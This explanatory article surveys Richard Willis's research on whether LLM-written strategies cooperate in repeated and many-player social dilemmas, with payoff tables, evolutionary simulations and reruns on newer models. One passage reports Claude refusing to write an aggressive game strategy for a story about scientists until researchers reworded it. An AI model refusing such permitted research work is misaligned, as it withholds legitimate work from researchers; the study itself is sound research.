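# Richard Willis on whether systems of LLM agents will cooperate

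## Richard Willis and the question he studies

Richard Willis is a postdoctoral researcher at King's College London who studies when self-interested artificial agents cooperate. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions according to a strategy. His recent studies concern agents whose behaviour comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In his experiments, the model writes a strategy and an ordinary program carries it out. Companies already sell LLM-based assistants that act for people with different interests. Willis wants to know how these assistants will treat one another and how that will affect everyone's results.

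Willis took a physics degree at Oxford and a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial, then worked as a research scientist in machine translation. He moved to a PhD at the Safe and Trusted AI doctoral training centre (STAI CDT) at King's because he wanted to work on AI "in a more fundamental way". In the STAI CDT's profile *Richard Willis*, the source of that quotation, he also wrote that AI has a good chance of transforming society in the coming decades, and that he would like to spend his career reducing its risks and increasing its benefits. He has said little else publicly about AI in general, and his other public statements are about cooperation.

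His doctorate examined how an environment shapes cooperation between agents, with the practical aim of designing mechanisms, such as rules or payments, that encourage it. With Yali Du of King's, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his principal supervisor, Michael Luck, he worked out how much of its reward each agent must share before cooperating is in its own interest. This work appeared in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). He also wrote a survey of the field, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023), with Du, Leibo and two others. His thesis does not appear to be public, so the papers are the best record of the doctorate.

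Willis's move to language models came with a new job. In April 2025 the doctoral centre announced that he would start in June as a postdoc on Du's project "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents". A government programme on risks to society's systems funded the project. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the institute picked 20 projects from over 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000. Du's lab lists him as a postdoc in King's College London's *Team Members*. An outdated university profile, King's College London's *Richard Willis*, lists him as a PhD student.

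### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant can gain by acting selfishly, though all do better if all cooperate. The smallest standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used these payoffs:

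| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant action. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

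A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 or 2 points, but the other player loses 3 or 4. The pair's total falls from 6 when both cooperate to 5 when one defects, and to 2 when both do.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, much as the theory predicts, whether or not they reason step by step before answering. They note that other recent studies found models with stronger reasoning to be less cooperative in such games. These results give little reason to expect that better models will cooperate of their own accord.

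In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet over many rounds. This changes their incentives, because each can respond to what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy is Tit-For-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two Tit-For-Tat players cooperate throughout, so over 1,000 rounds, the length of a match in the 2025 study, each collects 3,000 points. A player who always defects against Tit-For-Tat gets 5 points in the first round, 2 more than by cooperating, but only 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004.

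How long must the game last for this to work? Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Against Tit-For-Tat, a player has three plans worth comparing:

- Cooperating every time earns 3 per round, an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*).
- Defecting every time earns 5 once and 1 thereafter, which comes to 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Steady cooperation beats this when *p* is above one half.
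- Alternating, with a defection first and then a cooperative move while Tit-For-Tat retaliates, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *p*²). Steady cooperation beats this when *p* is above two thirds.

With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to Tit-For-Tat once the chance of meeting again exceeds two in three. The argument is weaker if the players know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so defecting in it goes unpunished. If both players expect this, nothing deters them from defecting in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round.

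Even when the game is repeated, the best strategy depends on the opponent, so neither Tit-For-Tat nor any other strategy is best against everyone. Defecting in every round scores highest against an opponent who always cooperates, earning 5 each time, and also against one who always defects. Cooperating scores higher only against an opponent who reciprocates. Because a strategy's score depends on which other strategies are present, Willis simulates whole populations of agents instead of testing one model at a time.

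Tit-For-Tat also depends on there being only two players, so that a retaliatory defection harms only the player who provoked it. In a group of fifty, defecting harms everyone else, including those who cooperated, and a player who sees only how many others cooperated cannot tell who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that such strategies are harder to apply in games with many players.

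### Assistants that each serve one user

Willis illustrated his reason for concern with an example in an interview, the STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025). An AI assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment could take the earliest slot, or it could book a later one and leave the earliest for someone who may be more urgently ill. He calls this a classic social dilemma between the individual's benefit in being seen quickly and the collective benefit of treating the neediest first.

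The example fits the definition slightly less well than the payoff table does. The players in the table are interchangeable, but patients differ in how urgently they need care. On any given morning, a person with a mild complaint who gives way loses out to the person in pain. Everyone does better under general restraint only over a longer period, in which each user will sometimes be the urgent case. The two patients also never meet, so neither can reward or punish the other's assistant. Tit-For-Tat works through repeated interaction with the same partner, which is missing here. Something else would have to maintain restraint, perhaps a booking system that requires a description of symptoms.

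People have always faced this choice when they ring a surgery. Willis is particularly worried that competition for users might push developers towards assistants that put the user's interests above everything else, with harmful results for society. He raises this as a possibility in the interview and gives no evidence that it is happening. Customers notice when they get a late appointment, but not which stranger got the early one. A developer whose assistant holds back on behalf of strangers is therefore at a disadvantage to its rivals, so developers face a social dilemma among themselves, as their users do. As part of the project, Willis planned a set of tests that developers could use to check how their models handle such situations.

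By 2026 the example had become more technical. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with a limit on how many requests it will handle. Each assistant can consume heavily for its user or hold back to keep the service available. If too many consume heavily, the service slows for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a norm. They also act too fast and too often for users to approve each decision. A user can realistically oversee only the general policy, so Willis's method has the model write out a whole strategy in advance for a person to read and, if necessary, reject.

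The paper also cites a real case. Crawlers competing to download training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down, though nobody had intended to attack them.

### Cooperative AI and skills that cut both ways

In each of these cases, the assistant works properly and does what its user wants. Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting a system to do what the people in charge of it intend. Success at that would not help solve Willis's problem.

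In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the neglected part Cooperative AI and proposed it as a field of research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a machine and the person it should answer to, while Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, between several parties whose preferences all count. Researchers in the field take those preferences as given and study trust, bargaining, communication and commitment. Leibo co-wrote the paper, and Willis's work clearly belongs to the research programme it proposed.

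Willis took up the same paper's warning that many of the skills an agent needs to cooperate are also useful for exploiting others. Understanding what others want helps an agent find both a deal and their weak points. An agent that can make its promises believable can do the same for its threats. Learning to recognise honest messages and send believable ones is good practice for deception. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues call such dual-use skills "differential capabilities" and credit the idea to Dafoe and colleagues.

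In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program that can detect whether its opponent answers defection with defection can use that ability to settle into steady cooperation with a Tit-For-Tat player. It can also use it to identify an opponent that never retaliates and take 5 points a round from them.

Dafoe and colleagues' working hypothesis was that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do good on the whole. They argued that gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as a chess club's rankings stay roughly the same when every member improves. They acknowledged that this holds best where coercion only transfers wealth. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because mutual defection destroys two thirds of the available total without either player successfully exploiting the other. The argument also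 requires the skills to be widely shared, which may not happen in a market where some people can afford much better assistants than others.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), again including Leibo, gave a broader account in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people would rather they competed, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Willis studies conflict, which in this sense includes depleting a fishery as well as fighting a war. The report's writers state explicitly that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

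Their everyday example complements the doctor's appointment. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. People could already do this by telephone, but hardly anyone would take the trouble. AI doesn't change the incentive here, but it removes the effort, and perhaps the embarrassment, that kept people from acting on it.

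The report also lists seven risk factors for failure, and the one closest to Willis's work is selection pressure. Developers and users keep some systems and drop others, which over time determines which dispositions become common. Hammond and colleagues expect trouble especially where people select systems for doing better than their rivals, since one agent's loss then counts as another's gain. In the 1,000-round match, the player who always defects finishes with 1,004 points and the Tit-For-Tat opponent with 999. Someone choosing the winner of that match would pick the defector, while someone choosing by total points would pick Tit-For-Tat, which earns 3,000 when it meets a copy of itself. Whether competition between assistants breeds aggression may depend a good deal on whether customers choose assistants for beating rivals or for their total results.

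Developers seldom test for any of this. Google DeepMind (2026), announcing new funding for research on the safety of interacting agents, observed that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. There is less agreement on what the missing tests should look like. The LessWrong post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* recommends measuring the individual capabilities and tendencies that make up cooperative behaviour, partly because simulated scenarios can be so unlike the settings in which LLM agents work. Willis and colleagues deliberately chose simple games. With only two possible actions, they can study a model's strategic reasoning separately from its skill at operating complicated software. They can also check how a strategy responds to every possible sequence of moves by its opponents, at least in a short game.

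## Testing strategies that language models write for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then simulated which kinds of strategy would spread if people copied the successful players. Both models date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current assistants would play. The test itself is less dated, since developers can repeat it on new models with the code Willis released for that purpose. Another researcher has since done so.

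### Whole strategies instead of single moves

Most earlier studies showed a model the game so far and asked for its next move, which models were bad at choosing. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that followed simple patterns. GPT-4 worked out the winning reply to an opponent that always made the same move in about three rounds, and it improved over time against one that cycled through the moves. None of the three models did well against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. Tit-For-Tat also copies its opponent's previous move, so a model with this weakness could play against it for a long time without connecting its own defections to the retaliation.

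A program can reliably keep track of an opponent's moves. Willis and colleagues found that many of the strategies their models wrote included working code to detect short patterns in those moves. The user can also read and test a program before using it.

A program written before the match cannot negotiate, ask the other side for an explanation or rethink its approach when something unforeseen happens, all of which an LLM-based assistant could do. The study therefore measures how well the models can plan for this game when told what attitude to take. It gives only indirect evidence of how they would behave from one decision to the next.

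### From prompt to program

Willis and colleagues asked for strategies with one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They made the request in three styles, to see how much the wording mattered:

- **Default:** They described the game and asked for a strategy in words.
- **Refine:** They took a Default strategy, asked the model to list its faults, and then asked for a rewrite that dealt with them.
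- **Prose:** They gave the model one of four real-world stories with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided the language of game theory. Once the model had a plan for the story, they described the game and asked it to adapt the plan.

Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in each style. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python so that differences in coding ability would not distort the comparison. The researchers checked the code by hand for safety. When they found a bug, they fixed it if they could tell what the model had intended. Otherwise, they discarded the strategy and had the model write another.

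One of the original Prose stories was about academic scientists deciding whether to share findings with a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. They needed 25 aggressive strategies to run the test, but Claude's refusals to exploit a colleague were some evidence of cooperative behavior, and the results do not count them.

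Even in the Prose style, both models produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that LLM agents will recognise such games in real situations and use what they know of game theory. The Prose results are weak evidence for this because the last step of the prompt told the models about the game.

### How the strategies played

All 75 strategies from one model and prompt style played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and the researchers ran each tournament 20 times. With the Default prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 98% to 100% of rounds. Most of them cooperated first and then followed something close to Tit-For-Tat. The aggressive strategies usually defected first. GPT-4o's cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent, and Claude's in 15% to 21%. Their opponents retaliated, so Claude's cooperative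 strategies cooperated in only 16% of rounds against aggressive ones, and GPT-4o's in 37%.

The average points per round, again for the Default prompt, were:

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4o, neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Claude, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
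| Claude, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Claude, neutral | 1.47 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against cooperative opponents, who earned 1.55. But a cooperative strategy facing the same opponents earned 3.00, nearly a point more than the aggressive strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies did not outscore their opponents by a meaningful margin.

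The neutral and cooperative rows are almost identical. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game, or may lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral. They suspect that training models to follow human values produced this lean. Another possibility is that Tit-For-Tat is the textbook answer to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model might well write something like it simply to get its user a good score.

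Aggression's one advantage was that it was the best reply to itself. Against an aggressive GPT-4o strategy, another aggressive strategy earned 1.81 and a cooperative one earned 1.55. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warned that a population of aggressive agents could therefore sustain itself. They made this point in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a three-page conference version of the study that covers only GPT-4o.

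The researchers also entered the three attitudes in a tournament against 11 standard strategies written by people, including Tit-For-Tat and one that moves at random. Across 200 repetitions, the cooperative and neutral attitudes did well and the aggressive one did poorly. Willis and colleagues accept that the aggressive attitude might have done better against other opponents.

### Selection and the starting mix

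To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard simulation of selection in a small population. It starts with 12 players, each with an attitude, and repeats three steps:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player, and its points are added up.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy. A player with twice the points of another is twice as likely to be picked.
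3. The copy replaces a player chosen completely at random.

The process stops when all 12 players have the same attitude. Every run ends this way because an attitude that dies out cannot return. The researchers ran the process 100 times for each condition. Half the conditions started with four players of each attitude, and the other half with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral.

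Some runs will end all-aggressive by luck. If attitude made no difference to points, each of the 12 original players would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population. Aggression would then take over in 33% of runs from the first starting mix and 67% from the second. Those are the baselines for judging the results, which were as follows:

| Runs ending all-aggressive | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | The same, with noise |
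|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance baseline** | **33%** | **33%** | **67%** | **67%** |
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

With 100 runs, these figures have a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points. Only one of the 24 results is above its baseline, Claude's 37% with Refine and noise, and that difference is within the error. The figures of 50% or 60% on the right are less alarming than they look, because those populations were two-thirds aggressive to begin with. In most conditions selection worked against aggression, and much of the apparent risk came from the starting mix.

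GPT-4o's 66% with the Default prompt needs explaining, because in that condition selection did nothing to reduce aggression. The payoff table shows why, by a calculation that is not in the paper. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, each of them meets seven other aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one cooperative and two neutral. Their points per round, summed over all 11 opponents, are:

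- Aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37
- Cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38

The starting mix happened to sit at the tipping point. With ten aggressive players, aggression is ahead by 20.64 to 18.49, and with six it is behind by 22.10 to 24.27. Working through the odds at every step, with cooperative and neutral players treated as one type, gives aggression a 61% chance of taking over from a start of eight. That is close to both the baseline and the observed 66%. (The three published shares for this condition add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

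For Claude, the same calculation gives 16.64 for an aggressive player and 20.23 for a cooperative one. Claude's aggressive strategies did so badly against everyone that aggression does better than cooperation only once 11 of the 12 players are aggressive. This fits the much lower figure of 36%.

Given the tipping point, the evenly mixed starting population favours cooperation. Neutral strategies behave like cooperative ones, so the population effectively has four aggressive players and eight that reciprocate.

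The design may also hide some danger because players inherit an attitude and draw one of its 25 strategies at random before each match. Willis and colleagues did this so that selection would act on the attitude and not on a few lucky programs. But they also report that some strategies were much better than others with the same attitude. Real users would copy the best program they could find, so one effective aggressive program could spread even if the average aggressive program is poor. The standard error measures only the randomness in the simulation, so it also leaves out the chance involved in which 25 strategies a model happened to write.

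### Noise

In half of the conditions, each player's chosen move had a 10% chance of switching to the opposite one, to represent mistakes in carrying out a decision. This hurts strategies that retaliate. One accidental defection between two Tit-For-Tat players starts a chain of retaliation that lasts until another accident changes it. Over a long match, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89.

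Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than either. With the Default prompt, their average score against each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07 under noise, and Willis and colleagues estimate that about half of all rounds were mutual defections. GPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62, so its strategies must have been somewhat forgiving. Claude did much better with the Prose prompt, averaging 2.51 under noise. Willis and colleagues think the real-world stories may have helped it allow for accidents.

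Noise raised the share of all-aggressive endings in 11 of 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues attribute this to noise making it unclear whether a defection was deliberate. An opponent then has less reason to punish it, so a moderately aggressive player can get away with more defections.

The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, that noise mostly weakens the selection against aggression. Under noise, the aggressive strategies never earned more than the cooperative or neutral ones against any opponent, but the gaps narrowed because cooperation became less profitable. When all attitudes earn about the same, luck decides more of the runs and the results move towards the baselines. In the condition where Claude's aggressive share reached 37%, the three attitudes would have started with totals of 22.4, 22.6 and 23.3, and the runs split 37%, 34% and 29%, roughly as they would by chance. Weaker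 selection is still a problem for a population that starts out aggressive.

### Does self-critique make aggression more viable?

Willis and colleagues' main warning is about the Refine prompt, which asks a model to criticise and improve its strategy. This is a common way to get better work from a model, and in their tests it narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies. They call this potentially dangerous, because users have more reason to choose aggression if it earns higher scores.

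The aggressive strategies earned more after self-critique. Against cooperative opponents, GPT-4o's went from 2.09 points a round to 2.57. However, their scores rose because they had become much milder and cooperated more, and their opponents gained twice as much, going from 1.55 to 2.53. Two aggressive players also did better against each other, earning 2.20 each instead of 1.81. An aggressive strategy was no longer the best reply to another aggressive one, because a cooperative strategy now earned 2.53 against it, while an aggressive one earned 2.20.

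All-aggressive endings were more common with Refine than with Default in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o with an aggressive majority and no noise, where the share of these endings fell from 66% with Default to 49% with Refine. In their conclusion, Willis and colleagues single out GPT-4o with an aggressive majority as a significant risk.

Counting aggressive endings is misleading if aggression itself has changed. A better measure is how many points a player earns per round in the final population, averaged over the endings that occurred. The paper does not report this, but its noiseless tables allow a rough calculation:

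| Average points per round at the end | Default | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, even start | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, aggressive majority | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude, even start | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude, aggressive majority | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Self-critique did no harm with GPT-4o and helped when most players started out aggressive. With Claude it did some harm, only part of which came from aggression. Claude's neutral strategies also scored lower against each other after Refine, averaging 2.50 instead of 2.98. The warning justifies testing, but these results do not show that self-critique generally makes populations worse off.

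### Reruns on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models, and then, in *Not a Monolith* (2026), on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Newer models have since overtaken most of these too. With 500 runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

The main result held up. From an even start without noise, aggression took over in 1% to 27% of runs, below the 33% baseline for every model and prompt style. But the results with both noise and an aggressive majority look worse than in 2025. Aggression exceeded the 67% baseline in 9 of 24 cases, reaching 80% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the simulation, so aggression seems to gain ground for some newer models under those conditions.

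Refine raised the aggressive share for all eight models when there was no noise. The largest increase was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an aggressive majority, from 12% to 59%. As in 2025, the aggression was milder with Refine than with Default. Two aggressive Claude strategies playing each other earned 1.00 each per round with Default, which means both always defected, and 2.43 with Refine.

In the second set of reruns, Zúñiga Bolívar also checked whether the model that writes the code affects the results, by having a different model translate about a tenth of the strategies again. The aggressive shares moved by no more than 4 points, but the lead switched between cooperative and neutral in 5 of 12 cases. These switches matter little because those two attitudes play almost the same way. Willis and colleagues had already used a single translator, GPT-4o, for every strategy in the 2025 study,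 although Zúñiga Bolívar presents using a single translator as a correction to that study.

### Selection in which agents learn from survivors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also applied selection to strategies written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agents played the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and the other receives double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. The donor could see what the recipient had given to someone else in the previous round, and a little further back along the chain of donations, so generosity could benefit a donor only through its reputation.

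Each run began with 12 agents using the same model. After 12 rounds the six richest survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations. Over five runs per model, donations tended to grow among Claude agents, shrank among GPT-4o agents, and showed no clear trend among Gemini agents. In one pair of examples, a first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20% of its resources, and a tenth-generation one planned to give 6%.

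Claude's success depended on how a run began. Cooperation took off in the three runs where the first generation gave 50% or more on average, and failed in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. There may be a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

Claude's lead over GPT-4o was clearer in Vallinder and Hughes's study than in Willis's, where the Default prompt was the only one with which Claude's populations ended all-aggressive markedly less often than GPT-4o's. The selfishness also arose differently in the two studies. Vallinder and Hughes told no agent to be aggressive, but GPT-4o's agents became less generous as each generation adapted the advice of the previous generation's richest members. Willis's 2025 simulation could not have produced this kind of decline, because the models had written all their strategies before selection began.

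## Testing large groups of agents

Every match in the 2025 study had two players. In 2026 Willis, Yali Du, Joel Leibo and Jianing Zhao, also of King's, studied games with groups of up to 256 players. Willis and colleagues posted a first version of this work in February. A workshop paper with different models and partly different methods followed in May. The results below come from the workshop paper unless stated otherwise.

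### Three games for many players

In each round, every agent either cooperates or defects. It then learns how many of the others cooperated but not which ones. A game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents know this in advance.

- **Public Goods Game:** Each player keeps one unit or pays it into a common fund, which the game doubles and splits equally among everyone.
- **Collective Risk Dilemma:** Each player keeps one unit or spends it on preventing a disaster, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group pays.
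- **Common Pool Resource:** Each player takes a single or a double share of a common stock, such as a forest, and what remains grows back up to a limit.

If *c* of the *n* players contribute to the public good, each contributor receives 2*c*/*n*, and each player who keeps the unit receives 2*c*/*n* + 1. In a group of four with three contributors, the contributors get 1.50 each and the fourth player gets 2.50. All four would get 2 if everyone contributed and 1 if nobody did.

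Uncooperative play does more damage in the game with a common stock. The stock regrows fully if everyone takes a single share, but one round in which everyone takes double destroys it permanently. By the paper's growth formula, it also shrinks towards zero if a third of the players always take double.

Willis and colleagues compare the games using welfare efficiency, which rescales the players' total reward so that 0 is the worst possible total in a game and 1 is the best. In the Public Goods Game, this equals the share of moves that are contributions. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, the worst outcome is falling one contributor short of the threshold, because many players then contribute for nothing. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes therefore scores 24%, which is easy to mistake for partial success.

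### Collective and selfish strategies

As in 2025, the models wrote whole strategies in advance. This time each model also turned its own strategies into code, and the researchers discarded only programs that failed to run. They kept programs with strategic mistakes, since a user's assistant would make them too.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each combination of attitude and game, 9,216 in all. The attitude was either collective or selfish, and each prompt used one of four words for it, such as "prosocial" or "opportunistic". The study had no neutral attitude, so it cannot show what these models do when a user gives no direction, which may well be the most common case.

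### Responses to every possible history

The researchers first tested each program on every possible history in a game with four players and seven rounds. Zero to three opponents may have cooperated in any round, which makes 5,461 possible histories before the last move. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers ran each program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated.

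Gemini's selfish and collective strategies were the hardest to tell apart. Its selfish strategies cooperated more than those of the other two models, and its collective strategies cooperated less. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round, when nobody can respond. Gemini's collective strategies often did too, except in the Collective Risk Dilemma.

The choice of word also mattered. With all three models, strategies written for the word "collective" in the Common Pool Resource game behaved more like the selfish set than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a "collective" assistant might get less restraint than if they had asked for an "altruistic" one.

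### Welfare as the selfish share grows

For the second analysis, the researchers mixed a single model's collective and selfish strategies in every possible proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They ran each mixture 200 times with different strategies. At a minimum, they wanted a model's collective strategies to do well when they were in the majority. Ideally, welfare would also fall only gradually as selfish agents were added.

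Gemini came closest to this, especially in the Public Goods Game. Willis and colleagues attribute this to its selfish strategies being more likely to cooperate in the first round. In the Common Pool Resource game, small groups of Gemini agents did well even when all of them were selfish. In the 64-player Collective Risk Dilemma, groups with a selfish majority never prevented the disaster, whichever model was used.

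The paper prints the most typical public goods program from each set, and GPT's pair shows how suddenly cooperation can collapse. The collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group does. The selfish one keeps its unit for two rounds, then contributes if at least half of the others have been doing so, and keeps its unit again in the last round. Tracing the code through 20 rounds in a group of four gives these totals, which are not in the paper:

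| Collective agents in the group | Welfare efficiency | Each collective agent earns | Each selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 40 | – |
| 3 | 96% | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 93% | 37 | 40 |
| 1 | 1% | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 0 | 0% | – | 20 |

With two selfish agents, the group still cooperates almost throughout. A third selfish agent ends cooperation after one round, and neither program ever cooperates again. Gemini's typical collective program, by contrast, has a 50% chance of contributing again in each round after a bad one, except the last. Claude's keeps contributing at least a quarter of the time even if no other agent does.

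### Cultural evolution among 512 users

The third analysis simulates users who copy whatever works for others. Each of 512 users has an assistant with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Every generation has three steps:

1. The simulation puts the assistants into random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another, until each has played four games.
2. Each user compares rewards with one other user, picked at random.
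3. The user may switch to that person's model and attitude. The chance is one half if their rewards are equal and rises with the other person's lead.

Users copy the model and attitude but not the program, which they probably haven't read. Only the second analysis uses groups of 256.

In groups of four, the populations ended with a welfare efficiency of 65% in the Public Goods Game, 57% in the Collective Risk Dilemma and 91% in the Common Pool Resource game. In groups of 64, efficiency was 4%, 23% and 15% respectively. At that size, only one move in 25 in the Public Goods Game was a contribution, and the 23% in the Collective Risk Dilemma is about what a group gets if nobody contributes to preventing the disaster.

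In an appendix, the researchers varied the strength of selection, meaning how strongly a difference in reward affects the chance of copying. The middle column for each group size holds the main results:

| Welfare efficiency | Groups of 4: weak | Standard | Strong | Groups of 64: weak | Standard | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 71% | 65% | 49% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective Risk | 67% | 57% | 56% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
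| Common Pool Resource | 83% | 91% | 94% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Large groups did far worse at every strength, though the exact levels depend on the strength used. Nobody has measured how readily real users switch assistants when they hear of someone doing better, so a figure such as 65% is not a forecast.

Selfish agents can take over a population without causing a poor outcome. With strong selection and groups of four, selfish Gemini agents made up 87% of the population in the Common Pool Resource game, but efficiency was 94% because they held back enough to preserve the stock. Selfish GPT agents did best in large groups playing the other two games, where the outcome was bad.

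### Why small groups can protect cooperation

In the first version of the paper, Willis and colleagues attributed the better results of small groups to group selection. Four collective agents sometimes end up in the same group by chance. They do much better than other groups, so users copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective agents by chance.

This explanation is incomplete for the Public Goods Game. If every agent's moves were fixed in advance, keeping the unit would always give an agent a higher payoff than contributing it, however the agents were grouped, so cooperation needs strategies that respond to what others do.

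GPT's two typical programs respond in this way. Suppose a quarter of the population uses the collective one and the rest the selfish one. Cooperation takes hold in a group of four if at least two members are collective. A collective agent is in such a group 58% of the time, compared with 16% for a selfish agent, because it is already one of the two. Selfish agents earn more than collective ones within every mixed group, but collective agents are in cooperating groups so much more often that they average 29.9 points to the selfish agents' 23.4.

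In a group of 64, the same programs need 32 collective agents to keep contributing, and a random group would have about 16, so contributions stop after the first round. The selfish agents finish about one point ahead. A single agent can rarely change the outcome in a group that large.

The example covers only two programs from one model, but a result in the appendix is consistent with it. When each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky and unlucky groups, efficiency in groups of four barely changed, at 63%, 57% and 90%. The advantage of small groups therefore seems to come more from average rewards than from occasional lucky groups.

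### Group size or weaker incentives?

The two experiments differed in how much an agent loses by contributing, as well as in group size. The Public Goods Game always doubles the fund, so a contributor in a group of *n* gets back 2/*n* of each unit paid in, which is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent therefore loses nearly twice as much per unit contributed in the larger group, while the total benefit to the group is the same.

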